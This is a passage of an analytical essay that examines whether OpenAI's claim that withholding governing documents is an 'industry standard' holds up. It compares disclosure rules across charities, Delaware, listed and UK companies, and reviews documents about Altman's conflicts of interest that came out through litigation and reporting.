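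Overseers may also receive information and fail to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers and expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The public cannot easily press an overseer to act on documents it has not seen.

There is a case for publishing documents even where overseers already have access to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, accepts that an agency or a certified auditor is sometimes the right audience. But it concludes that policy should often give priority to public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm and governments have limited resources. For example, Alnoor Ebrahim, an outside academic,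 noticed from a public form that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission.

### Why documents may change little

Bommasani and colleagues favour more transparency, but they also state the sceptics' main premise. They describe transparency as "instrumental, rather than terminal", meaning it is useful only for what it helps people do. They regard it as a foundation for accountability that is often not enough without a way to verify what companies disclose. Its effects are hard to measure because they are diffuse and indirect.

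The report also does not directly support publishing bylaws. It calls for more disclosure about how developers acquire data, keep models safe, protect them from theft, test them before release, and affect society afterwards, but does not list bylaws or conflict-of-interest policies. It draws on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 15% for information about a model's effects after release. An advocate could extend the report's general argument that disclosure reveals the motives and evidence behind a company's decisions, but would have to argue separately that governing documents reveal them too.

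Lévesque objects that the structures themselves may not matter much. After comparing Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Lévesque concludes that, despite their different legal forms, they "ultimately move to the beat of the market". AI development takes so much capital that each company has to keep attracting money, and when the mission conflicts with financial interest, financial interest prevails. *Coming Soon*, an advance summary of the report (Lévesque, 2026), adds that stock-market listings intensify this pressure. If this is right, a developer's need for cash predicts its conduct better than its charter does.

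OpenAI dropped the word "safely" even though it had to report the change publicly, which is evidence for the sceptics as well. Ebrahim blamed OpenAI's board for apparently abandoning its mission of safety and the two attorneys general for letting that happen. All but one of the directors sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company, so Ebrahim doubted that they could oversee themselves.

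Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a published record imposes no consequences by itself. They draw on institutional theory, which holds that organisations can adopt structures that make them look legitimate without changing their daily work. A board could publish an excellent conflict-of-interest policy and ignore it. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect laboratories to respond to the paper's proposal with fluent answers that nobody can check, and investors to conclude that someone has dealt with the problem. Publication would then do harm by reassuring people without cause.

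Lévesque's conclusion is sweeping for a comparison of three companies, and the documents still matter when companies face market pressure. Suppose a board approves a release that its safety staff opposed. If the bylaws let investors replace the directors at will, the structure never protected the mission, and the company needs new rules. If independent directors could have blocked the release but chose not to, they failed to use the protection they had, and the company needs new directors. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened without the documents.

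Lévesque's research also relied on such papers, including Anthropic's certificates of incorporation and OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption. The report concludes with ways to hold the companies to their missions, including shareholder activism and the disclosure duties of listed companies. The sceptical argument is therefore more convincing against relying on publication alone than against publishing at all.

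### Tobacco and oil companies' papers

Internal documents have been important in other industries. Bommasani and colleagues use the history of tobacco and oil companies to show what can happen when a business knows more about a danger than the public does.

By the 1950s, outside researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research, as their internal documents later revealed, but publicly emphasised uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive said. The first US regulation, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Litigation eventually forced them to share their evidence, and in 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, agreeing to payments estimated at $200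 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

The oil industry's record is similar. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the institute produced a booklet that played down the risks, six months after an engineer warned its own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

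Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share these industries' motives or will follow the same path. They note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

The analogy is also limited because the tobacco and oil papers contained findings about harm, which the companies contradicted in public, while bylaws and conflict-of-interest policies contain no such findings. The equivalents at an AI developer would be unpublished test results, incident reports and internal safety reviews.

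Governing documents are less directly connected to such cases. Someone at each company had the authority to keep the research quiet. The bylaws could have helped outsiders identify that person, and a conflict-of-interest policy could have shown whether people with money at stake had to stand aside. Publishing these documents would help assign responsibility and might deter some concealment, but this is a much weaker reason for publication than a hidden danger to the public.

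The tobacco case also gives little reason to rely on publication alone. The companies still distorted public understanding after the Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that an industry's claims need independent verification. They draw the same lesson from the oil companies, arguing that outside assessment could have given policymakers better evidence for an effective response.

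### Four questions that divide the positions

Someone could accept the values behind all three positions and still not know which to adopt. The choice depends largely on four questions.

1. **What is normal for comparable organisations?** If similar bodies routinely publish their bylaws and conflict-of-interest policies, OpenAI's appeal to industry standards fails. If almost none do, advocates of publication must explain why AI developers should be an exception.
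2. **What do the hidden papers contain?** The case for publication is stronger if documents that have surfaced revealed facts that changed what outsiders could reasonably believe or do. Sceptics would expect such papers to be dull, or to have no effect on events.
3. **What does publication cost?** Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a modest administrative and reputational cost, while developers fear lawsuits and lost advantages. The experience of organisations that have opened their documents can show which expectation is closer to the truth.
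4. **Are overseers enough?** Tiered disclosure works if attorneys general, regulators and auditors receive the full papers, understand them and use their powers. If they often miss problems or decline to act, the public has a stronger claim to read the papers itself.

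## Is withholding the industry standard?

OpenAI's spokesperson told WIRED that the organisation followed industry standards by not distributing internal documents, but did not say which industry. In 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled private companies, and its competitors included parts of two listed groups, Alphabet and Meta. Charities, private companies and listed companies have different legal duties and habits, so the accuracy of the spokesperson's claim may depend on which of them OpenAI is compared with.

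"Distributing" is also ambiguous, since it can mean posting a document for everyone or sending a copy to a person who asks. Surveys of disclosure mostly count what organisations post, whereas OpenAI had told the IRS that it would provide documents on request.

### What US charities must show

US tax law keeps ordinary taxpayers' returns confidential but lets anyone see those of charities. Brody's *Sunshine and Shadows on Charity Governance* describes this as a reversal of the usual presumption of privacy. Since 1987, tax-exempt organisations have had to provide their Form 990 on demand.

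A charity must also show its application for tax exemption, including the supporting documents and any letter the IRS sent about it, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. It must keep each return available for three years, with its schedules and attachments. It usually has to provide copies immediately to someone who asks in person and within 30 days to someone who asks in writing, but it may charge a reasonable copying fee. It can avoid having to fill individual requests by posting the documents online in an approved format, including in a database run by another organisation. Most charities may leave out their donors' names.

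In its instructions for line 19, the IRS explains that federal tax law does not require a charity to publish its bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements unless they were part of a form that is itself public. The IRS tells charities that do not publish any of these documents to write "No documents available to the public."

Under the exception for public forms, a charity has to show whatever it attached to its application. When OpenAI applied in 2016, the IRS asked for the founding document, any bylaws, and a copy of the conflict-of-interest policy if the applicant had adopted one that followed the IRS's sample. But OpenAI applied three years before it created its for-profit arm, so a reader could learn from these documents how its founders meant to run a small research charity, and very little about who could dismiss Altman in 2023.

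The IRS still had a reason to ask about documents it cannot make charities publish. Brody argues that the agency signals which practices are desirable by asking about them, and expects most organisations to want to answer "yes" to its governance questions. This pressure is weaker for line 19, which asks about showing the documents to the public. In *Governing Body, Policies and Disclosure Sections of the Form 990*, the accounting firm Kahn Litwin offers to help clients write new policies if they cannot answer "yes" to the questions about having them, but it considers "no" as acceptable as "yes" on line 19.

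California is stricter about accounts. A charity with gross revenue of $2 million or more must have an independent accountant audit its annual financial statements, and must let the public inspect them within nine months of the end of its financial year, according to the California Attorney General's summary of the law, *Nonprofit Integrity Act* (2004). LCW, a California law firm, notes that the disclosure duty does not cover the management letter, in which auditors typically tell the board about weaknesses they found, and that some organisations, including schools, are exempt.

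The threshold explains why OpenAI had to disclose so little despite its size. Its nonprofit reported 2022 revenue of about a fiftieth of the amount that triggers the duty, because the subsidiaries earned the money. The law reproduced in Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011) mentions consolidated accounts only to let an organisation that controls a charity prepare them, whereas at OpenAI the charity controlled the subsidiaries.

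That has probably changed since then. The foundation gave away more in 2025 than it had owned at the start of the year, so it almost certainly took in more than $2 million. If so, the public should have been able to inspect its audited accounts for 2025 by the end of September 2026. It is less clear whether those accounts would include the operating company, OpenAI Group. Standard accounting rules generally make a parent consolidate a company in which it holds most of the votes, but the foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group's stock and controls it by other means.

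### What US charities do show

Disclosure among charities varies by document and by the size of the charity. In 2008 GuideStar, which collected nonprofits' tax returns in an online database, reviewed 1,837 nonprofit websites. NonProfit PRO's *GuideStar Analysis Finds 9 Out of 10 Nonprofits Embracing On-line Disclosure* reports that 93% described their programmes, 43% posted an annual report and 13% posted audited accounts. Only 3% posted the IRS letter recognising their tax exemption, although that letter is a public document. Many of these charities had plainly not thought to post a harmless document, or saw no reason to, rather than wanting to keep it secret.

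Those figures are old, and posting a file has become easier, but later research still found many charities that disclosed little. *Transparency Boosts Donations, Even for Struggling Charities, Study Finds*, a 2019 article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, describes a sample of more than 14,000 nonprofits, about 16% of which had earned a GuideStar seal for the depth of the information they provided. *The impact of online financial disclosure and donations in nonprofits* examined 3,217 organisations and found that many had not followed recommendations to put their financial information on their own websites.

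Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, told WIRED that most of some 900 large charities that rely on donations do post their accounts. These charities are better known and have more staff than a typical charity, and their donors expect to see where the money goes. OpenAI's nonprofit was also well known, but by 2022 it received almost no donations. A critic could fairly cite these charities to show that publishing accounts is normal for a prominent charity, while OpenAI could reply that it was not asking the public for money.

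Form 990 only partly makes up for missing accounts. *Research Note* (2026), a *Nonprofit and Voluntary Sector Quarterly* article on the quality of the form's data, points out that the data are unaudited and follow tax rules instead of the accounting standards auditors apply.

There is less evidence about bylaws. The National Council of Nonprofits told WIRED that it is uncommon for nonprofits to publish them. A Journal of Accountancy article, *What does it mean to be transparent*, is consistent with this. It notes that Form 990 includes questions about governing documents and conflict-of-interest policies, but its examples of items worth posting are the IRS letter and the audited accounts.

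In one tax return in ProPublica's database, a nonprofit states that it makes its governing documents, policies and financial statements available upon request. In another, a volunteer-run organisation reports that it posts all of its governing documents and reports on its website. Two returns are too few to establish what is typical, but the National Council of Nonprofits gave WIRED its broader impression that "upon request" is a stock answer that accountants supply.

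This remark supports the innocent explanation of OpenAI's old answer. But if the phrase is a stock answer, then many charities tell the IRS that the public can have their documents, and their professed standard is to provide them. OpenAI departed from that standard when it refused to give WIRED its documents.

Counting the answers to line 19 would show how many charities make the promise. This is feasible because the IRS releases electronically filed returns as data, but each organisation answers in its own words, so a researcher would have to sort thousands of sentences. The count would not show how many charities keep the promise. To find that out, someone would have to write to a broad sample of them and ask for the bylaws. The three refusals WIRED received cannot be taken as representative of charities in general, because all three organisations had links to Altman.

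### Private companies and their stockholders

Charities can keep more of their affairs private without giving up their charitable status. Brody notes that a nonprofit can run charitable activities through a for-profit affiliate, whose tax returns are confidential. An affiliate can also raise money by selling shares, which was the reason OpenAI gave for its for-profit arm, but its tax returns are confidential whatever the motive.

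A private Delaware corporation discloses very little to the public. It files its certificate of incorporation and a short annual report naming its directors. It does not have to file its bylaws with the state, and no general law requires it to publish its accounts, conflict-of-interest rules or minutes. If the industry standard is what private US companies do, OpenAI's statement was correct for nearly every document WIRED might have wanted.

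Delaware gives a company's owners much stronger rights. Section 220 of its General Corporation Law lets stockholders inspect "books and records" for a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to their interest as stockholders. A stockholder who suspects mismanagement can use the section, but must show the court some credible basis for the suspicion. A reporter or customer who owns no stock has no such right.

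Delaware narrowed the section in March 2025. Stockholders had sometimes persuaded judges to order companies to hand over emails and other informal records, and companies complained about the cost. The amended law lists what "books and records" now means:

- the certificate of incorporation and the bylaws
- minutes of stockholders' meetings and messages to stockholders, for the past three years
- minutes of the board and its committees, and the materials directors received for their decisions
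- annual financial statements for the past three years
- certain agreements between the company and its stockholders
- questionnaires in which directors and officers answer questions about their independence.

A stockholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable precision, and each record must relate specifically to the purpose. The company can set reasonable confidentiality requirements and limits on use. To get a record that isn't on the list, a stockholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is necessary.

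Even after the change, the list includes almost every kind of document that OpenAI withheld from WIRED. Delaware's legislators evidently regard bylaws, accounts, minutes and declarations of interest as what an owner needs to judge the directors. They chose to give owners these documents under conditions of confidentiality, which resembles the tiered disclosure some reformers want for AI developers.

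OpenAI's nonprofit had no owners who could use this right to inspect documents. Delaware applies its rules about stockholders to a nonprofit's members, and OpenAI told the IRS that its members are its directors. The right therefore belonged to the directors, who had written the documents. The attorneys general were the only outsiders with a comparable power.

OpenAI Group has had stockholders since October 2025, and they can demand records under section 220. One is the OpenAI Foundation, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, so mostly the same people would make and receive its request. Investors and employees with stock have a more independent interest, but the company could require them to keep what they learn confidential.

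### Public benefit corporations

Delaware law gives the public no right to see a public benefit corporation's reports, even though the company's legal purpose includes a benefit to other people. At least once every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. It must include the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company succeeded.

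The directors choose both the objectives and the standards. A company can write stricter terms into its certificate or bylaws, such as a yearly report, publication or the use of an outside standard, but the law does not require it to. To find out whether OpenAI Group or Anthropic has bound itself to publish the statement, a reader would have to check those documents.

Some other states require more, following a model law under which a benefit corporation must prepare an annual report against a third-party standard and post it on its website. The law professor Haskell Murray checked early compliance in 2015 and found that fewer than one company in ten had met the requirement. Most of the companies were small and new, and the authorities had little means of punishing them, so the result may not predict how a company under constant press attention would behave. But it shows that a legal duty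 to publish may achieve little when nobody enforces it. It also illustrates a problem with defining the industry standard as what most companies do, because by that definition the standard was to break the reporting law.

### Companies with listed shares

When a company lists on a stock market, most of its governing documents become public. The SEC requires listed companies to file their certificate of incorporation and bylaws as exhibits, which anyone can read for free in its online database. If the board amends the bylaws, the company generally has to report the change within four business days. Companies must also file voting trust agreements and important contracts, but they can black out passages that are not material and that they treat as confidential.

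The SEC's rules on conflicts of interest are more specific than anything on Form 990. Under a threshold set in 2006, a company must disclose any deal over $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a large owner or a close relative of one has a material interest, including the person's name and the amount. It must also describe how it reviews and approves such deals. If this rule applied to OpenAI, it would cover large purchases by the operating company from a business in which Altman had a material stake. The nonprofit's Form 990 leaves those purchases out.

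The SEC also asks a listed company whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive and senior finance staff, which should cover how they handle conflicts of interest. The company must either explain why it has no code or file it, post it or send a free copy to anyone who asks. The main US stock exchanges go further and require a public code that covers all directors, officers and employees. Individual directors' declarations and the minutes stay private.

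Disclosing a company's rules in full does not give the reader any power over the company. Alphabet and Meta both have classes of stock with extra votes, which give their founders a far larger share of the votes than of the capital. Anyone can learn this from the companies' filings, but ordinary stockholders still cannot outvote the founders.

### Britain's open register

Companies in the United Kingdom must make certain documents public whether or not they have sold shares on a market. Companies House, the national registry, publishes each company's articles of association, which serve much the same purpose as a US corporation's certificate and bylaws combined. If shareholders amend the articles, the company must file the new version. The registry also lists each company's directors and the people who hold significant control. All of this is free to read online for around five million companies.

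Companies must also file annual accounts, and small companies can give less detail. Larger companies' accounts include notes on related-party transactions, though a wholly owned subsidiary can usually leave out dealings with the rest of its group. The register does not contain conflict-of-interest policies, board minutes or the declarations of interest that directors make to one another.

British disclosure rules have a well-known gap, because many companies adopt standard articles and put the terms that matter in a private shareholders' agreement. A right to veto a sale or appoint a director may appear only in that agreement. Publishing one document can therefore lead companies to move sensitive terms into another, and an AI developer that published its bylaws could do the same with a voting agreement. Even so, the British system undermines any general claim that a private company cannot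 operate if its constitution is public.

### The AI developers compared with one another

"Industry" most naturally means other AI developers. When OpenAI refused WIRED's request in December 2023, anyone could read the bylaws of two of its main US rivals, Alphabet and Meta, because both were publicly traded. The other two, Anthropic and xAI, were private and had not published theirs. Of the three developers that Lévesque compares, only Alphabet, which has the most conventional corporate form, had its current bylaws open to the public at the time.

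Legal requirements explain this split better than shared custom does. Listed developers published what the SEC required, and private ones published what Delaware or another state required. Anthropic came under the SEC's requirements when it prepared to sell shares in 2026. OpenAI could truthfully have said that private AI developers did not volunteer their governing documents, but "industry standards" suggests a norm the whole field had considered and accepted.

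Google DeepMind shows how a developer's openness can vary within one corporate group. Its main British company, DeepMind Technologies, files accounts and articles of association with Companies House. The 2019 accounts show that it lost £477 million and that another company in the group wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Since its income came from sister companies, the accounts were a poor guide to the commercial value of its research. British and American filings also did not cover everything about its governance. Google agreed to set up an AI ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but never published a list of the members.

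Meta's Oversight Board is the clearest example of a technology company's arrangement going beyond the legal minimum. The board reviews decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A trust funds and protects it, and the Oversight Board (2019) has published the full trust agreement, including the amended text of December 2025.

The agreement sets out the most important rules for a body of this kind. Meta cannot revoke the trust, but the trustees need Meta's consent to amend the agreement. Changing the Oversight Board's charter requires the approval of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members. The agreement also covers how trustees are appointed, removed and paid, and reserves some decisions for Meta. One clause lets Meta take assets out of the trust if it replaces them with others of equal value. The charter and bylaws are attached, along with the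 operating agreement of the company that runs the board day to day.

This shows readers where the Oversight Board's independence ends. Meta gave up most of its authority over the trust but kept a veto over changes to the basic rules. A website summary could have accurately called the board independent without mentioning the veto.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is comparable because it is also a Delaware purpose trust. In the years before its listing, Anthropic explained the trust in public posts but kept the agreement itself private. Anthropic's trust can choose most of the company's directors, whereas the Oversight Board decides on posts and advises on policy. Investors therefore have far more reason to negotiate over the terms of Anthropic's trust, and an opponent has more reason to study them. But this greater power also gives outsiders a stronger reason to read the agreement. Meta's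 example shows that a company and its lawyers can publish such a document, with its amendments, and continue operating.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores AI developers on how much they tell the public about their models. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points out of 100. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since revised their questions, so the drop partly reflects a harder test.

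The index covers topics such as training data, computing power, safety tests and the effects of a model's use. It does not measure whether a developer publishes its bylaws or conflict-of-interest policy, and a company can do well on one kind of disclosure and badly on the other. Meta, which is publicly traded, publishes its bylaws yet scored lower than OpenAI. The range of scores is still relevant to whether withholding is the industry standard. IBM scored 95 in the same year that xAI scored 14. The two companies sell competing products, so competition alone does not force all developers to the same level of openness.

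### The claim, document by document

The table shows what each group discloses to the general public. "Common" and "rare" describe voluntary practice. The entries for private companies are based on what the law leaves to their discretion and on the general absence of such documents from public view, rather than on a survey like GuideStar's.

| Group | Certificate of incorporation or equivalent | Bylaws or equivalent | Conflict-of-interest rules | Full accounts | Minutes and internal reviews |
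|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US charities | Required | Rare to post; an offer on request appears to be common | Much like bylaws, on thinner evidence | Common among large donor-funded charities; required in California above $2 million in revenue | Rare |
| Private Delaware corporations | Required | Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| Delaware public benefit corporations without listed shares | Required | Rare | Rare | Rare; stockholders get a benefit statement | Rare |
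| US-listed companies | Required | Required | Required, as a code of ethics and a description of how the company reviews deals | Required | Rare |
| UK companies | Required | Required | Rare | Required, in less detail for small companies | Rare |

OpenAI's statement is most accurate for minutes and internal reviews. Organisations in every group keep them private, and charities do not have to mention them at line 19. If WIRED had asked for the minutes of the meeting at which the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI could have replied that almost all organisations keep such minutes private.

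For bylaws, the sentence is right about what US charities and private companies post, but wrong about listed companies and British companies. It is also a poor answer to WIRED, which had asked for a copy. Other charities appear to promise copies routinely.

The same reasoning applies to the conflict-of-interest policy, though there is less evidence on either side. Few charities seem to post theirs. Listed companies have to publish a code that deals with conflicts, which suggests the contents are not especially sensitive.

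OpenAI's claim is weakest for its financial accounts. Most large donor-funded charities post theirs, California requires charities above a modest size to disclose them, and listed companies and British companies must file them. The financial statement OpenAI gave WIRED arguably met the standard for charities, but it left out the business. Private companies commonly withhold such figures, so OpenAI followed their custom while it had the tax status and public image of a charity.

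OpenAI's claim is therefore close to true if the comparison is with private US companies, but that comparison needs to be justified. A private company's owners can inspect its bylaws and accounts, and the public has usually been given no assurance that depends on those documents. OpenAI's nonprofit had no owners and said its primary duty was to humanity, so the people it existed to benefit had fewer rights to see its rules than a small investor has in an ordinary firm.

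Even if withholding is common, that does not show it is justified. Common practice is some evidence of a good reason, because many boards and their lawyers have separately made the same decision. But it may also reflect a lack of public interest. Nobody asks most charities for their bylaws, so their boards have never had to decide whether to release them. A food bank's practice is also a weak guide for a charity that controls one of the world's largest AI developers.

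A practice can also be standard in an industry and still be poor. Brody cites a survey by Francie Ostrower of the Urban Institute, a research organisation, which asked nonprofits about business dealings with their board members. Among those that reported none, 75% did not require board members to disclose their financial interests in companies that did business with the nonprofit, so they could not have known whether their answer was right.

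The British company register is a better guide to whether withholding bylaws is necessary. British private companies publish their rules for appointing and removing directors, and DeepMind did so for years while it competed with OpenAI for staff and results. If publication did serious damage in itself, these companies would have suffered it. The comparison is imperfect, because British companies can keep some terms in private side agreements and few of them face an opponent as determined as Musk. Even so, these rules are public in Britain and can stay private in Delaware mainly because the laws differ, rather than because publishing them is dangerous.

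## What courts, leaks and inquiries brought out about OpenAI

OpenAI's bylaws may be as ordinary as those of a British private company, but since December 2023 reporters, former employees and Musk's lawyers have made many of its other internal papers public. These papers give some idea of what outsiders didn't know, and of whether an overseer who had read them earlier might have acted differently.

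The evidence is skewed because people who leak documents or produce them in a lawsuit usually choose damaging ones. Minutes showing that a director declared a conflict of interest and left the room, for example, are unlikely to be leaked. The documents can show that particular things happened at OpenAI, but they are a poor guide to how often.

| Paper | Who had it | How long it stayed private | How it came out |
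|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent to buy chips from Rain, a start-up that Altman had backed | OpenAI, Rain and investors whom Rain approached | Four years, 2019 to 2023 | WIRED obtained a copy |
| Ownership papers of the OpenAI Startup Fund | Altman and the fund's managers | Up to three years, 2021 to 2024 | Axios reported who owned the fund |
| Exit agreements for departing staff | OpenAI and the staff concerned | More than a year | Former staff spoke to Vox, which published documents |
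| Memo accusing Altman of lying | OpenAI's directors in 2023 | About two years | Evidence in Musk's lawsuit, then The New Yorker |
| Findings of the review of Altman's dismissal | The law firm and the directors | Still private | OpenAI released a summary in March 2024 |
| Values of Altman's stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI | Altman; the board's chair says he was open about his outside involvements | Until May 2026 | Musk's lawyer showed a list in court |

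The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exhibits released up to 1 May 2026. They include tax returns, founding certificates and a term sheet for investors, but not OpenAI's bylaws or conflict-of-interest policy, the two documents that WIRED asked for.

### The letter of intent to Rain

Rain began in 2017 with a plan to build chips that imitate features of the human brain. Altman invested in the company in 2018. In 2019, when Altman was its chief executive, OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips when they became available.

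WIRED reported on the letter in December 2023, the same month OpenAI refused WIRED's request for the conflict-of-interest policy. According to a summary by the news site OODA Loop, WIRED had seen a copy of the deal and Rain's disclosures to investors, and Rain had told investors that Altman had personally invested more than $1 million. According to The Decoder, WIRED had also obtained deal documents for a $33 million funding round.

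OpenAI never paid the $51 million, which was roughly what its nonprofit had spent in all of 2018. The purchase depended on a successful trial of the chips, according to The Information, a technology news site, and OpenAI bought none. Rain later failed to find a buyer and lost almost all its staff. OpenAI considered buying the company but took only some of its patents.

Even a nonbinding letter can benefit an investor. Rain had no finished chip and told investors it hoped to ship the first ones as early as October 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. A prospective order from a leading AI developer would have made Rain easier to fund, which could have raised the value of Altman's shares at no cost to OpenAI. Altman probably made little from Rain in the end, but directors have to judge a conflict before they know how the deal will turn out.

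The IRS offers charities a sample conflict-of-interest policy. If OpenAI had followed it in 2019, the letter would have gone through these steps:

1. Altman tells the directors about his investment and all the important facts. The sample covers companies with which the charity is still negotiating, so a nonbinding letter should count.
2. He leaves the room while the other directors decide whether a conflict exists.
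3. If it does, he may present the case for the deal, but must leave again before the discussion and vote. The chair can appoint someone without an interest to look for alternatives, such as another chip supplier.
4. If OpenAI cannot reasonably get a better deal elsewhere, the disinterested directors vote on whether this one is fair and in OpenAI's interest.
5. The minutes record the interest, the people present, the alternatives and the votes.

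OpenAI may have done all this, but outsiders could not check any of it in 2019. Form 990 would not have helped, because its questions about insiders' business dealings cover actual transactions, and OpenAI had paid Rain nothing. Since WIRED's report, outsiders have known the agreement's date, amount and nonbinding terms, and the minimum size of Altman's investment. They still cannot check whether the directors knew about the investment, whether Altman left the room, or whether anyone looked at another supplier. A reader could learn from the published policy which steps OpenAI had to take, but would need the minutes to learn whether it took them.

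Stock-market rules might not have required disclosure of the letter either. Under the SEC's rule on related-party transactions, an executive generally has no material interest in a deal if the only link is a stake of less than 10% in the other company. Altman's percentage stake in Rain is not public.

An attorney general who saw the letter in 2019 would have had little to act on, since no money had been paid. The letter would have been more useful to OpenAI's directors, because it could have led them to ask about Altman's other investments. By 2023 they were uneasy about how little they knew about those investments, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in the House Oversight Committee's (2026) letter to Altman.

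### Altman's other holdings and the Startup Fund

Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, produced a much longer list in court on 12 May 2026. It showed Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, valued at more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). About $1.7 billion of that was in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. He also had $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Rain is not among the nine, although OpenAI had bought some of its patents. Altman may no longer have held anything of value there, or whoever compiled the list may not have counted the patent purchase as business with OpenAI.

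Altman's stake in the chip maker Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, so he had little to gain personally from its $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI. He had more to gain from Helion, where his stake was worth $1.7 billion. According to reporting cited in the House committee's letter, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous figure. If his stake had risen in the same proportion, he would have gained more than $8 billion on paper.

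Altman asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies signed an energy agreement in 2024. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the companies were discussing a larger deal.

Altman's stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million when the company listed its shares in 2024, and OpenAI agreed a content partnership with Reddit that May. Molo accused him of an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that other people were in the room, that the board was to approve the final terms, and that this was a "standard corporate recusal".

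Whether Altman broke a rule depends on what OpenAI's policy required. The IRS sample policy requires an interested director to leave during the discussion and the vote, but does not mention negotiating. Many organisations also bar such a director from the negotiations. Altman's account would probably be a complete defence under a policy like the IRS sample, but an admission of a breach under the stricter kind. This is the clearest case in which the document WIRED requested would change an outsider's conclusion.

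OpenAI's main reply is that its directors know about these interests. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*. Taylor is in a position to know, but his testimony concerns the present board, and he joined only after Altman's dismissal.

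The House committee's letter also offers some support for the developers' argument that the prospect of disclosure discourages employees from writing candidly. Some employees reportedly stayed out of an internal chat channel about the Helion investment because they feared their words might end up in court. Their doubts would have been useful to the board.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, also has such ties. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* reports that he confirmed in court that he owned almost $30 billion of the company, which the public had not known until then. The tax return for 2022 had given only the number of insiders who held profits interests. Brockman also held stakes in two start-ups that Altman had backed, and a percentage of Altman's family fund. A director who relied on Brockman's opinion of a deal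 involving Altman would have wanted to know about the family fund.

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, and presented it as the company's own fund. Axios reported in February 2024 that Altman legally owned it. OpenAI said that it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. By the end of March, OpenAI had transferred control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

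That May, Helen Toner said Altman had never told the board that he owned the fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Her account and OpenAI's can both be true, because someone can legally own a fund manager without taking a share of the profits. Ownership still gave Altman control over which start-ups received money, and the directors could not approve or forbid an arrangement they did not know about. Fund managers generally have to name their owners in SEC filings, so a careful outsider may have been able to learn of Altman's ownership before some of OpenAI's directors did.

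### The memos and the review of Altman's dismissal

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. But the directors also had a written report that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, had prepared at the request of other directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI. According to an account of Sutskever's testimony in Piedmont Exedra (2026), a California news site, the board relied partly on this report when it voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Five days later Sutskever voted to bring Altman back, because he feared that the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

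In a deposition for Musk's case in October 2025, Sutskever said that most of the report's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the other people involved. But Tasha McCauley, another director who voted for the dismissal, described similar concerns from her own experience. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her as saying that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

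Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published more of this material in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents. They drew on Sutskever's memos and those of Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

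OpenAI has long argued that its most prominent critics have commercial interests. This argument has some merit here, because Sutskever and Amodei both went on to found competing companies and readers cannot assess the motives of unnamed sources. But both men compiled their memos while they still worked at OpenAI, so rivalry cannot fully explain what they wrote.

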